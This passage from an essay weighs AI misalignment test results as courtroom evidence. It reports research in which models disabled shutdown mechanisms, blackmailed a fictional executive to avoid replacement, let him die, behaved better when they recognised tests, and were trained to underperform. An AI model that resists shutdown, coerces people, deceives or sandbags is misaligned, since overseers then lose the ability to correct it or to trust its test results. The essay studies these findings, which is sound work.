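Palisade Research, an American non-profit, asked thirteen models to solve simple problems on a computer. Partway through, they received a message that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Over more than 100,000 trials, several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Some did so even when expressly instructed not to interfere, in the worst case 97 per cent of the time. The results varied considerably with the wording and position of the instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined Palisade's earlier results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two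 OpenAI models stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Some of the failures may therefore be false alarms, caused by confusion about what the user wanted.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave sixteen models control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In a more contrived scenario, a majority of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals, and reported no such behaviour in real use at the time.

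A test that nearly every model fails does little to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If, again with invented figures, 96 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of safe ones would resort to blackmail in this scenario, a failure would raise the probability of danger from 2 per cent to only about 2.4 per cent. The starting figure of 2 per cent may be far too low if "dangerous" means capable of serious misconduct under extreme pressure, since any model willing to blackmail someone would then count. But that definition also covers many models that would never face such pressure, so q, the chance that a dangerous model kills, must be lower.

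Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one from a test and one from ordinary use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges.

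Even the most encouraging test results are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate at which the o3 model acted covertly against its instructions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was in a test, and this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had briefly examined Claude Opus 4.6 and found nothing glaringly wrong. But the model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way.

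In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo trained a simple deception detector on the internal activity of a Llama model. When they set it to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their experiments. This is better than the invented test, but the researchers had created the situations in which the model lied, and the detector judged only single answers. A model that deceives someone once under instruction may have no dangerous goals. The researchers did not consider the detector good enough to be a robust defence.

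The UK AI Security Institute reported less encouraging results in December 2025 from a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. The other team could not reliably identify which ones. Its most effective method was to train the models briefly on correct answers, which restored the suppressed abilities. But this sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

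### What a court could infer

When American federal judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence, they consider, among other things, its known or potential error rate. An engineer's expert witness could seldom give an error rate for a misalignment test. Researchers can't measure what share of dangerous models a test catches without many models they know to be dangerous, and most of those available are ones they made dangerous on purpose. They would also need models they knew to be safe in order to measure false alarms, and passing other tests does not prove that a model is safe.

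A court could still draw conclusions from a failed test. If the model disabled an off-switch in a test, it was able to do so and would do it in at least one situation. The closer that situation was to the one the engineer faced, the more the result would support her. A test on an exact copy of the waterworks' controls, with the same instructions and safeguards as the real plant, would be far more useful to a jury than the one with the fictional executive's emails. A model's setup can greatly change how it behaves, as OpenAI's figures after the attack on Hugging Face suggest.

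A pass would do little to help the prosecution if the model had probably recognised the test, because its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do in the plant. An engineer who ignored the result and relied on draft commands in the live system would have a good answer. But she could not treat good behaviour as evidence of concealment, because if passing and failing both counted as signs of danger, no test could ever show that a model was safe.

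The court would also have to distinguish between what was true of the model and what the engineer could reasonably believe. Under the rule in *Goetz*, she does not have to prove that the model was dangerous. Even if a test was too uncertain to prove the danger, an expert might still testify that competent engineers relied on such tests, which would support her claim that she acted reasonably. If the developer's own report had warned that the test often produced false alarms, the prosecution could use that warning as evidence that she should have looked further.
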